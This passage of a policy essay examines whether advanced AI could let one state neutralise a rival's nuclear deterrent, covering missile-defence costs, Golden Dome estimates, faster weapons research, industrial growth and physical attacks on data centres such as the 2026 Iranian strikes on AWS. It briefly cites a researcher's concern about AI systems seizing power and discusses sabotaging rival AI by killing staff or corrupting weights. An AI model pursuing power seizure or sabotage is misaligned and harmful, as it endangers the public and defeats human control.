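If the order gets through, the attacker has up to three chances to intercept the missiles. The first is the *boost phase*, when the rocket is still burning brightly, is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads. But this phase lasts less than three minutes for a modern solid-fuel missile, according to the physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego in War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. The launch also usually happens far from the attacker's bases.

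In the *midcourse phase*, the warheads coast through space for perhaps 20 to 45 minutes. The defender has more time, and interceptors at one base can protect a very large area. The main difficulty is decoys. Space has no air to slow a light balloon down, so it keeps pace with a heavy warhead, and the defender has to tell them apart or shoot at everything. Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors.

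In the *terminal phase*, atmospheric drag slows the light decoys and exposes the warheads, but only about 30 seconds remain by then. Each battery can protect only a small area, so a country would need a great many to cover its cities.

The United States has one system designed to protect the whole country from intercontinental missiles. It intercepts warheads in midcourse, using 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Pimpale estimates that each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96 per cent if the misses are independent, but they may not be, since a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all four. Four per warhead is also enough for only 11 warheads, and even if the misses are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the 11 gets through. Russia has a comparable defence only around Moscow,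 and China has no publicly known nationwide system.

The United States has spent almost $500 billion on ballistic missile defence in 70 years, according to *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025). Lamb and Grego judge that no system has yet been shown to be capable of intercepting even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They say the tests of the midcourse system were scripted and included no realistic decoys or attacks on its sensors. The 55 per cent figure may therefore be too high for a real war, though the tests' limitations do not prove that the system would fail.

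AI might help sort warheads from decoys by combining data from several sensors. Winter-Levy objected that such software needs reliable examples of enemy decoys, which the enemy hides. The enemy could also change how its decoys behave in tests so that the software learns from misleading data.

Pimpale prefers a physical test to tell warheads from decoys, in which a laser pulse vaporises a little of an object's surface. The vapour pushes a light decoy off course but hardly moves a heavy warhead. Lamb and Grego think that lasers useful against missiles or warheads would take decades to develop, if they are feasible at all. Their objection applies mainly to lasers that destroy targets. Telling warheads from decoys takes much less energy, but no country is known to have a laser system in service that can do it.

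### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump proposed a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome. He later said it would cost $175 billion and be ready in about three years. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the Pentagon's latest estimate is about $185 billion through 2035. The first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect equipment the armed forces already own. It is meant to deter a decapitation strike or a limited attack by a state such as North Korea. The second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet.

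The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system roughly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, complains in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) that outsiders simply multiply the price of older systems. The CBO and Pentagon estimates also cover different things. The Pentagon has not published its full design, so CBO had to assume one, and the Pentagon may be planning something smaller.

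Interceptors in orbit account for $743 billion of CBO's total, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. That would pay to keep 7,800 of them in space, enough to engage ten missiles at once. CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the nuclear forces they already have.

Stopping ten missiles takes 7,800 interceptors because almost all of the interceptors are too far away to reach the missiles at any given moment. To reach a rising missile in time, an interceptor has to orbit only 300 to 500 km up, where a satellite circles the Earth at nearly 8 km a second and cannot stay over one spot. If the satellite can fire an interceptor at 4 km a second and has two minutes before the missile burns out, it can hit anything within 480 km, an area of about one seven-hundredth of the Earth's surface. With three minutes, it can reach 720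 km and cover more than twice the area.

The number of interceptors needed therefore depends heavily on the time available. CBO allows three to five minutes and estimates that 780 interceptors in orbit would be needed for each missile. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a 2025 American Physical Society study, chaired by Lamb, which found that hundreds might be needed for one older missile and at least 1,600 for one with solid fuel, which burns out sooner.

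The Pentagon may never deploy these interceptors. It has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion and wants tests in orbit by 2028. But Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that high costs might keep them out of the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Officials have since dropped several companies from parts of the competition, including SpaceX from the control software, Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump* reports. The newspaper adds that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, doubt the project is worth its cost.

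### What would 100,000 interceptors cost?

Pimpale agrees that stopping a full Russian attack is probably impossible. In his scenario, the defence would only have to stop the few dozen missiles that were left after a first strike. He estimates that AI could make it possible to put 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion:

cost = number of interceptors × (weight × launch price per kg + price of an interceptor)

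He assumes that each interceptor weighs 1,000 kg and costs $100,000, and that launch costs $100 per kg. Each would then cost $200,000 to build and put in orbit, and 100,000 of them would cost $20 billion.

Both prices are forecasts. The launch price depends on SpaceX routinely reusing its Starship rocket, and the interceptor price depends on AI doing most of the intellectual work. Pimpale gives $1,600 per kg as the current price on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. For the interceptors, he starts from Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American project of the late 1980s, and calculates a price of $0.88 million to $1.47 million each in today's money. At $1,600 per kg and $1 million per interceptor, each one would cost $2.6 million in orbit, for a total of $260 billion, 13 times his estimate.

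His $20 billion also leaves out the cost of replacements. The thin air at these heights drags satellites down. CBO expects each interceptor to last about five years, so a constellation of 100,000 would need 20,000 replacements a year.

| Prices used | First 100,000 | Replacements per year | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's forecast | $20 billion | $4 billion | $80 billion |
| Falcon 9 and Brilliant Pebbles | $260 billion | $52 billion | $1.04 trillion |
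| CBO's $22 million each, including launch | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion | $8.8 trillion |

The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence. It could easily afford the constellation at Pimpale's prices. It could also afford it at the Falcon 9 and Brilliant Pebbles prices if it gave up other things, but it could not afford it at CBO's. Wilkins reports another high estimate, from the American Enterprise Institute, of up to $6 trillion for as many as 85,400 interceptors.

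Cheaper rockets would do little to close this gap, because launches make up less than 5 per cent of CBO's cost for the orbital layer. The interceptors would have to become much cheaper. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of an interceptor roughly tenfold, which would bring the Brilliant Pebbles price down to his figure of $100,000. But nobody ever produced Brilliant Pebbles, so that price was only an estimate. The same cut to CBO's figure of $22 million would bring each interceptor down to $2.2 million, and the first 100,000 would cost $220 billion.

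How many missiles the constellation could stop is also uncertain. Pimpale assumes that stopping each missile in a salvo from one place requires 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so 100,000 could stop ten. Lamb and Grego give one Russian submarine 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, more than the 64 warheads it normally carries. By Pimpale's ratio, six of those missiles, with nearly 40 warheads, would get past the interceptors in orbit. A Chinese submarine has far fewer warheads, 12, but if each is on its own missile, two would still get through.

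This ratio may be too pessimistic. 100,000 interceptors could stop 128 missiles at CBO's ratio of 780 interceptors per missile, or 62 at the American Physical Society's ratio of 1,600. Pimpale also assumes that a submarine fires about one missile a minute. A satellite in low orbit moves about 460 km in that time, so other interceptors come within reach between launches. If the submarine fired faster, fewer would do so.

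These corrections partly cancel out. At CBO's ratio, stopping 16 missiles takes about 12,500 interceptors, which would cost about $27 billion at $2.2 million each. So a figure near $20 billion could be about right for a single submarine, if AI cuts the price tenfold. It would be too low for missiles that burn out faster than CBO assumes. Two submarines firing side by side would roughly double the cost. CBO designed its constellation against regional powers such as North Korea, so one that had to cover every ocean might need more satellites.

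Ground-based interceptors would have to stop whatever got past the ones in orbit. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, and that each could carry tens of small "kill vehicles" to hit separate warheads. He considers it highly likely that hundreds of these interceptors could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. Silos cost about $21 million apiece, mostly for labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper, so he suggests putting several interceptors in each one. The interceptors would still need a way to deal with decoys.

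A state could not build such a defence in secret. Putting 100,000 tonnes into orbit would take 1,000 launches of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes. Pimpale allows three to five years for construction and accepts that everyone would see it. That undermines his plan for a surprise attack in peacetime, because a rival that saw the interceptors being launched could disperse its launchers and submarines and build more warheads and decoys. Pimpale says that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its stockpile in the 1980s in response to American work on missile defence. Better AI could help the attacker quickly design responses to these countermeasures, but Pimpale expects production lines and rocket launches to determine how fast each side could adapt.

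### Weapons that avoid missile defence

Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a weapon that arrives by sea or road. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles on its own and explode off a coastal city. Russia claims the torpedo can reach 100 knots (185 km/h) and wait on the seabed before an attack.

Pimpale does not consider Poseidon a major threat. Outsiders have verified little of what Russia claims about it, and a first strike should destroy most of the submarines that launch it. It can hit only coastal targets, so a defender could place active sonar near the most valuable cities and stop it with ordinary torpedoes. If the sonar can detect it at 50 to 100 km, Pimpale's range for detecting submarines, the defender would have 16 to 32 minutes to stop a Poseidon travelling at full speed. The defender's torpedoes would probably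 have to meet it head-on, because few could catch it from behind.

He adds that a state able to find every missile submarine could also find a Poseidon. That argument works only if the search succeeds. Missile defence is there in case it fails, and a state that missed a submarine may have missed a Poseidon too. His point about coastal sonar doesn't have this weakness, but the state would need sonar and torpedoes in place at every large port before it attacked.

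A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory in advance, as Winter-Levy suggested with Ukraine's smuggled drones in mind. No interceptor could stop them. But each additional device raises the risk of discovery, and if the rival found one in peacetime, that could start the war the device was meant to prevent. To deter an attack, the owner has to reveal that the devices exist, which gives the rival a reason to search for them. A few might survive that search, but they would be a much less reliable deterrent than a submarine.

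### How many surviving warheads are too many?

Strategists disagree about what an attacker gains by reducing retaliation without eliminating it. Those who think in terms of *assured destruction* ask only whether the victim can still do unacceptable damage. If it can, destroying more of its arsenal changes little. Winter-Levy reasoned this way when he said that one escaped submarine would probably rule out any meaningful victory. Supporters of *damage limitation* answer that losing five cities is a much smaller disaster than losing fifty. On this view, stopping any warhead is worthwhile, and a state that expects to lose less can take greater risks.

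Suppose that one Russian submarine survives with 64 warheads, and that three layers of defence each stop 80 per cent of what reaches them. On average, half a warhead gets through, and there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does. If decoys defeat the midcourse layer completely, the average rises to 2.6 warheads, and the chance of at least one getting through rises to 93 per cent. A supporter of damage limitation would emphasise that the defence still stops 96 per cent of the warheads, but a leader who refuses to lose a single city would consider the first strike almost certain to fail.

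In peacetime, a leader who doesn't attack will usually lose no cities, and few gains from disarming a rival would be worth losing even one. But a leader who is convinced that the enemy is about to launch its whole arsenal might expect to lose far more by waiting than by attacking. Striking first to limit damage therefore makes most sense in a crisis. However, the enemy would have dispersed its forces by then, so far more weapons would survive the strike and the defence would have to stop them.

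The number of surviving warheads may also matter less than each side's willingness to use them or risk their use. Winter-Levy said contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on what matters most to Russia. A government that had just lost most of its arsenal would be fighting for survival, so its threat to fire its last 20 warheads could be easy to believe. The attacker could not count beforehand on that government negotiating instead, though Pimpale may be right that it would rather do so. Even during negotiations, it could still destroy several of the attacker's cities.

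## Would faster research and production matter more than any single weapon?

Cyber attacks, drone swarms, disarming strikes and missile defences all have weaknesses that a rival can exploit, often cheaply. A state with a large enough lead in AI might not need any one of them to work for long, because it could have a new weapon by the time its rival had countered the last. On this argument, AI would be decisive because it gave a state a lead in designing and making weapons of every kind.

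*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares this with the Cold War, when each new technology arrived slowly enough for the other side to respond. If the United States had suddenly acquired a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union caught up. AI that automated military research might put one country years or decades ahead in several fields at once.

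### Wonder weapons and conquistadors

In a narrower version of the argument, the advantage comes from one sudden breakthrough. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned the US Senate that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, might produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His testimony drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd at RAND, an American research organisation. His example is a cyber attack that could completely disable the victim's ability to retaliate in cyberspace. Such an attack would still leave the victim's nuclear weapons in place.

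Mitre treats a broader shift in military power as a separate problem. AGI might change whether it is easier to hide or to find, or whether a few precise weapons beat many crude ones. Such changes would favour whichever state adapted best, even if no single invention decided the war.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that modest advantages can be enough to win. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean. All three had far fewer soldiers than their enemies. Kokotajlo thinks they won by combining somewhat better technology with experience of conquest and shrewd diplomacy. About 98 per cent of Cortés's army were local allies. Kokotajlo was mainly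 concerned with AI systems that might seize power, but a government with very good AI advisers could use the same combination.

Kokotajlo answers the usual objection, that European diseases had already wrecked the American empires, by pointing out that disease did not help Albuquerque. He kept his conclusion after reading three histories of the conquests. The Aztecs and Incas also had no experience of such an enemy and little time to adapt, which matters more for a war between major powers. Later Inca forces did better in open battle once they were used to horses. Japan had more time after Western powers arrived in the 1850s, and it modernised its army and kept its independence. The United States, China and Russia have studied each other for decades, and each could destroy the others' cities, which the Aztecs could not do to Spain. Still, the conquests show that a state can lose to an enemy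 with several moderate advantages at once, if those advantages arrive faster than the state can learn.

### Could AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

Pimpale supports his forecast of a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware with the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American companies that launch satellites.

| Spending | Share at the two companies | What it mostly pays for |
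|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Engineers, analysis, test facilities |
| Administration | 21–22% | Finance, contracts, legal work, sales |
| Cost of revenue | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials and parts |

AI could do much of the first two kinds of work. Suppose it cuts their cost by 90 per cent and the cost of revenue by 30 per cent, since welding and raw materials would still cost money. At a company that spends 48 per cent on research, 21 per cent on administration and 31 per cent on production, every $100 of spending becomes:

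(0.1 × 69) + (0.7 × 31) = $28.60

At a company with shares of 28, 21 and 51 per cent, it becomes $40.60. Costs therefore fall by a factor of about three and a half at the first company and two and a half at the second. A tenfold reduction requires the cost of revenue to fall by 90 per cent as well. Even if research and administration became free, the cost of revenue would have to fall by 68 per cent at the first company and 80 per cent at the second.

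Pimpale's partial answer is that the parts a company buys also contain a lot of desk work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. The rest is mostly research and testing. If half of the cost of revenue went on parts like this and their price fell by 90 per cent, total costs would fall by a factor of about four to five. He also expects larger savings on defence products, because they require more paperwork and staff with security clearances.

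But star trackers are expensive partly because companies make so few of them, and a state could solve that problem without AI by ordering more. Suppose a missile costs $1 billion to develop and $500,000 to make. If the state buys 100, each costs $10.5 million, and cutting the development cost by 90 per cent reduces that to $1.5 million, a seventh of the original cost. If it buys 100,000, each costs $510,000, and the same cut saves less than 2 per cent.

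AI that automates only desk work would therefore make small batches of many different weapons much cheaper, but it would lower the price of mass-produced weapons much less. This would help a state that wanted to replace its designs every few months. It would help less with the tenfold price cut that a vast constellation of orbital interceptors might need. Pimpale says his forecast does not require progress in robotics, but on his own cost shares, a tenfold cut requires cheaper physical production, and robots are the most obvious way to get it.

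### What faster research would still have to wait for

To explain why experiments would limit faster research, Pimpale cites Amdahl's Law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of development time that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. If a missile takes five years to develop, with three for design and two for building and testing prototypes, p is 0.6. If AI makes design ten times faster, s is 10 and the whole programme runs 2.2 times faster. Even if design took no time, building and testing the prototypes would still take two years.

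The share p can grow. Better simulations might replace some tests, and a rich state could run several tests at once. But a simulation is reliable only where somebody has checked it against real measurements, which are scarcest for the most novel weapons. Once the design is finished, producing the weapon requires a factory, machine tools and materials, and crews must train with it before they can use it in a war.

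So far, the evidence of faster research comes mainly from software and mathematics, which don't have to wait for physical work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code and that AI has begun to prove open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's own models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. That share does not measure how much faster the company's research goes, because people still choose most of the projects and wait for the results of experiments.

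Pimpale says current models are poor at physical reasoning. He attributes this to a lack of training data and expects AI companies to fix it quickly once it becomes valuable. He may well be right, but progress in code and mathematics is weak evidence for his timetable in hardware, because a computer can check a program or a formal proof almost at once, while engineers have to fire a rocket engine to find out whether it works.

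### Factories that build factories

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen if AI could do physical work too. Today, a country that builds more factories soon runs out of people to work in them, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. If robots could staff the factories and the factories could make more robots, the country could reinvest most of its output and keep growing. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, calls this an industrial explosion.

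Binder estimated the speed from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Using the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand, Binder found that a fully automated economy with the production methods of 2017 could double its output about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, though to well under two years, and reinvesting only half the output would make it 20 months. The cost of robots hardly affects the result, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

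The beginning would be much slower, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. In the short run, the prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery and construction workers. A government that wanted to use the boom to build weapons would compete for the same machines.

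Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that the tables accurately describe an economy that still works much as it did when the government collected the data. An economy run by machines would differ far more from the America of 2017. Binder also assumes AI that can do any job a person can, and he says current systems are not close to that. His calculation does weaken one common objection, since it requires no new science and mineral shortages alone would not stop the growth.

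Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. If two economies both double every year, the ratio between them stays the same. The larger one pulls further ahead in relative terms only if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts twice as large as another and quadruples, the smaller one grows by only 60 per cent in the same time, so the ratio between them rises from two to five.

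Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable gain would give the United States about 70 per cent.

Forethought's strongest objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They could take apart any robot the leader sold and learn from any AI it let them use. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a country could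 outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely case is the United States and its allies extending their controls on chip exports.

One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because a company staffed by AI has no employees to bribe or recruit as spies. He thinks a head start of years would definitely let even a small nation outgrow everyone else, and one of months might, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. His prediction about copying seems most plausible for software that never leaves the data centre, and less so for weapons, which the enemy can photograph, capture and copy, as both armies in Ukraine do with each other's drones.

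### How armed forces absorb new technology

An invention adds nothing to a country's military strength until its forces can use it. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, objects to looking for the AI equivalent of the nuclear bomb. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the American government adopts them slowly because of its bureaucracy and budget process. China might make the same breakthroughs later but adopt them faster.

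In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how electricity affected armed forces. They found that general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed effects, and that armed forces gain most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in the new technology. Ding has since applied similar reasoning to whole economies, arguing that the country that spreads such a technology fastest gains power, even if another country invented it. The United States may be doing badly at this, since Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index ranks it 24th in the use of AI.

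Office software can spread quickly even in a large bureaucracy. The Pentagon's internal AI service, GenAI.mil, reached 1.7 million active users in roughly six months, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). That is more than 42 per cent of the department's people. Officials launched it 54 days after receiving the order. The Carnegie Endowment expects physical autonomous systems to spread more slowly than AI for analysing intelligence or supporting decisions. The Pentagon's drone orders have arrived slowly, which is consistent with that expectation.

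Unlike a user correcting an AI's draft, an army cannot correct a missile after firing it, so it has to test the missile first. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon cut the staff of its main independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Less testing gets weapons into service sooner but leaves leaders less sure that the weapons will work, which matters most for a disarming strike.

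War can shorten these delays, as it did with AI guidance for drones in Ukraine, where soldiers could try a drone and report problems to the manufacturer the next day. But nobody can develop an anti-submarine system or a missile defence against a nuclear power that way.

Binder thinks slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion. He calls a delay of a few years "a rounding error" because AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. He is right if the aim is to forecast world economic growth, but in a contest between two states, a few years could easily be longer than the leader's advantage.

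### How long is a seven-month lead?

Pimpale roughly estimates that the United States leads China in AI by seven months, though the lead could grow, shrink or reverse. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, stresses that crossing some threshold a week before China would not give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. The size of the gap after a seven-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates for cyber tasks, the leader's AI could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's could. If the doubling time slowed to two years, the leader's tasks would be only about 1.2 times as long.

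Faster AI progress makes the gap larger but does not give the leader more months to build anything. If the leader needed two to five years to turn its lead into a disarming strike, as Pimpale estimates, a rival seven months behind would reach the leader's starting level of AI with 17 to 53 months left. The leader's AI would also have improved by then, so the rival would still be behind, but it would have time to cover roads and build decoys.

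The leader therefore needs its lead to widen, or a rival that cannot use the time. The lead could widen if AI took over AI research, because the country with the better AI would then improve it faster. Pimpale adds that rival laboratories stay close in capability partly because researchers who change jobs take secrets with them, and governments may stop this. Delaney notes that a rival might still keep up by stealing the leader's model weights, though China might not have enough computing power to make full use of them. The leader's advantage would also last longer if it could sabotage the rival's AI, but the rival has the same reason to sabotage the leader's.

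In production, the value of a head start depends on how fast output grows. If two countries begin with equal industries and later grow at the same rate, the one that starts first stays ahead by a factor of 2^(head start ÷ doubling time):

| Head start | Output doubles every 4 years | Every 20 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 2.3 times | 4 times |
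| 5 years | 2.4 times | 8 times | 32 times |

Binder considers a leader that is two years ahead when production doubles every year, which gives it four times its rival's production. That would be a very large advantage in a conventional war. At the slower growth rate he expects at first, a two-year lead would give an advantage of only about 40 per cent, and a seven-month lead about 10 per cent. Either of these smaller advantages could disappear if the follower avoided repeating the leader's mistakes.

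### Better software or more factories?

The United States leads in AI, but China leads in manufacturing. China makes more than ten times as much steel as the United States and builds far more ships, though its total manufacturing output is somewhat less than twice as large by value. If China began an industrial explosion with twice as much industry, the United States would have to start one doubling earlier to draw level. A doubling takes a year at Binder's fastest rate and about four years at the initial growth rate of electricity generation, so a seven-month lead would not be enough in either case.

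This comparison leaves out chips, which an automated factory needs to run its AI. China has fewer of the best chips, and Delaney thinks this could keep it from being competitive even if it had the same AI models. But American companies depend on chips from Taiwan, and a war might cut off that supply. Forethought argues that no country could make advanced chips alone without a large short-term loss of output.

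Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if it lost the race to AGI. A government that can allocate land, power and workers to one site might get through the slow early years of industrial growth sooner. Pimpale expects long timelines to favour China because they would give it more time to build chip plants and power stations before AGI arrives.

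A software lead would therefore matter more in a short war, or in the first year or two after a breakthrough. It would let a country find targets faster, write better guidance software for missiles it already owned, and attack networks before defenders had fixed them. Over a contest of five or ten years, factories would probably matter more, unless the AI leader could also use its allies' factories. The United States and its allies produce more than half of world output, so an American lead in AI would be far more useful with Germany, Japan and South Korea than without them.

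Russia has no comparable lead in either. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that nuclear weapons would give threatened states time, which China could use to improve its own AI and protect its arsenal. Russia could do little with that time unless China supplied it with chips and models. Its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete, leaving it with nuclear threats that are hard to use for any purpose other than survival. Russia could lose its place as a major power, but its missiles could still reach American cities for as long as it kept them working.

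## Can a rival's AI be disabled, and for how long?

A state that is behind in AI could attack the leader's AI instead of trying to catch up, and the leader could attack its rivals' AI to stay ahead. Missiles can destroy data centres, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy elsewhere, and the weapons that AI has already helped to build would remain.

### The parts of an AI arsenal

The parts of an AI arsenal differ greatly in how exposed they are and how quickly a state could replace them. The replacement times below are rough estimates, since nobody has destroyed most of these parts on a large scale.

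| Part | Exposure | Copies or substitutes | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Few, large and easy to find | Very few for the best chips | Several years |
| Chips | Mostly concentrated in data centres | Other chips, if the state has any to spare | Months to years, depending on the factories |
| Data centres | Large and lightly defended from the air | Other data centres with spare capacity | Months to years |
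| Power supply | Power stations and lines stand in the open | Backup generators, other lines | Hours to years |
| Model weights | Vulnerable to theft and tampering | As many as the owner makes | Hours if a copy survives, months if not |
| Staff | Mostly civilians with little protection | Colleagues and other companies | Years for the most experienced |
| Models already in use | Spread across offices and weapons | Many | Hours to days, if the weights survive |

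Chip factories are probably the hardest part to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML depends on Zeiss for optics. Pimpale estimates that a Chinese attack on Taiwan would probably deprive the United States of new chips for several years, until TSMC's new factories in Arizona could make up the loss. He expects both the United States and China to have complete chip industries at home by 2030. But even if an attacker destroyed every factory, the chips already in data centres would keep running, so the victim would feel the loss only gradually.

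Data centres are much easier to disable. Their cooling units and generators are outdoors, so an attacker doesn't have to hit the halls where the chips are. An attacker could also cut the power or the fibre-optic cables, and Delaney suggests that a foreign government might secretly hire local criminals to do it. He also lists nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. He thinks a few could set a country's AI back by years, but the country could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own.

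Model weights are the hardest part to destroy, since even several terabytes fit on a hard drive. If saboteurs corrupt the weights, the owner can restore a clean copy once it notices. Stealing the weights leaves the original in place, so theft helps a follower catch up but does not disable the leader. A rival may not need the file, because it can train its own model on answers from the leader's model. According to Pimpale, Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of trying this.

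Killing researchers could slow a programme for longer. Pimpale cites Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who thought that assassinating Iran's nuclear scientists had delayed its nuclear programme more than cyber attacks had. The killings removed experienced people, forced Iran to spend effort on security and frightened other scientists into leaving. Pimpale thinks the same would apply to AI, where very high salaries suggest that a few people matter a great deal. However, AI companies quickly adopt each other's methods. The step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model soon appeared in models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, so killing the people who invented a method would not remove it from the industry.

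### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence about physical attacks comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. The UAE strikes were the first known deliberate air attacks on data centres.

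Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. AWS customers elsewhere seem to have noticed little. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasts these local effects with earlier AWS software failures that caused outages around the world.

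AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres up to 100 km apart, so that if one zone fails, others can take over. The attacks overwhelmed this arrangement. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, and the whole region went offline. Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* cites a Financial Times report of an Iranian strike on Amazon's operations there at about that time. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain data hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but by then the region had been offline for months.

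The outage has lasted much longer than the Viasat outage in Ukraine or the blackout in Caracas. More than six months after the first strikes, AWS had restored only five services at each location, and more than 130 in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain. Data stored only in one of the three UAE zones could not be recovered either, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In late October AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and did not expect to give another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

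AWS began advising customers to move their work out of Bahrain after the first strike, and most did so before AWS's Bahrain region went offline in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The UAE, which normally makes many organisations keep their data in the country, let some move it abroad. A few drones put data centres out of action for more than half a year, but most users lost service for a much shorter time because they moved their work elsewhere.

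Nobody has shown that the strikes had any military effect. The American armed forces use AWS for some of their work, including running Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks, and Iran's Fars News Agency described the Bahrain attack as a way of finding out how such centres supported the enemy. AWS declined to comment. RUSI considers it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings held any military work. If they did, AWS could have moved it elsewhere, as it did with the banks' work.

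These were ordinary cloud data centres, so the attacks are only indirect evidence about frontier AI. A data centre for training AI is usually much larger, which makes it easier to hit. It costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, mainly because of the chips. Its work would also be harder to move. A banking app needs a tiny share of the capacity in AWS's 39 regions, whereas a company that loses its largest training site may have no other site big enough for the work.

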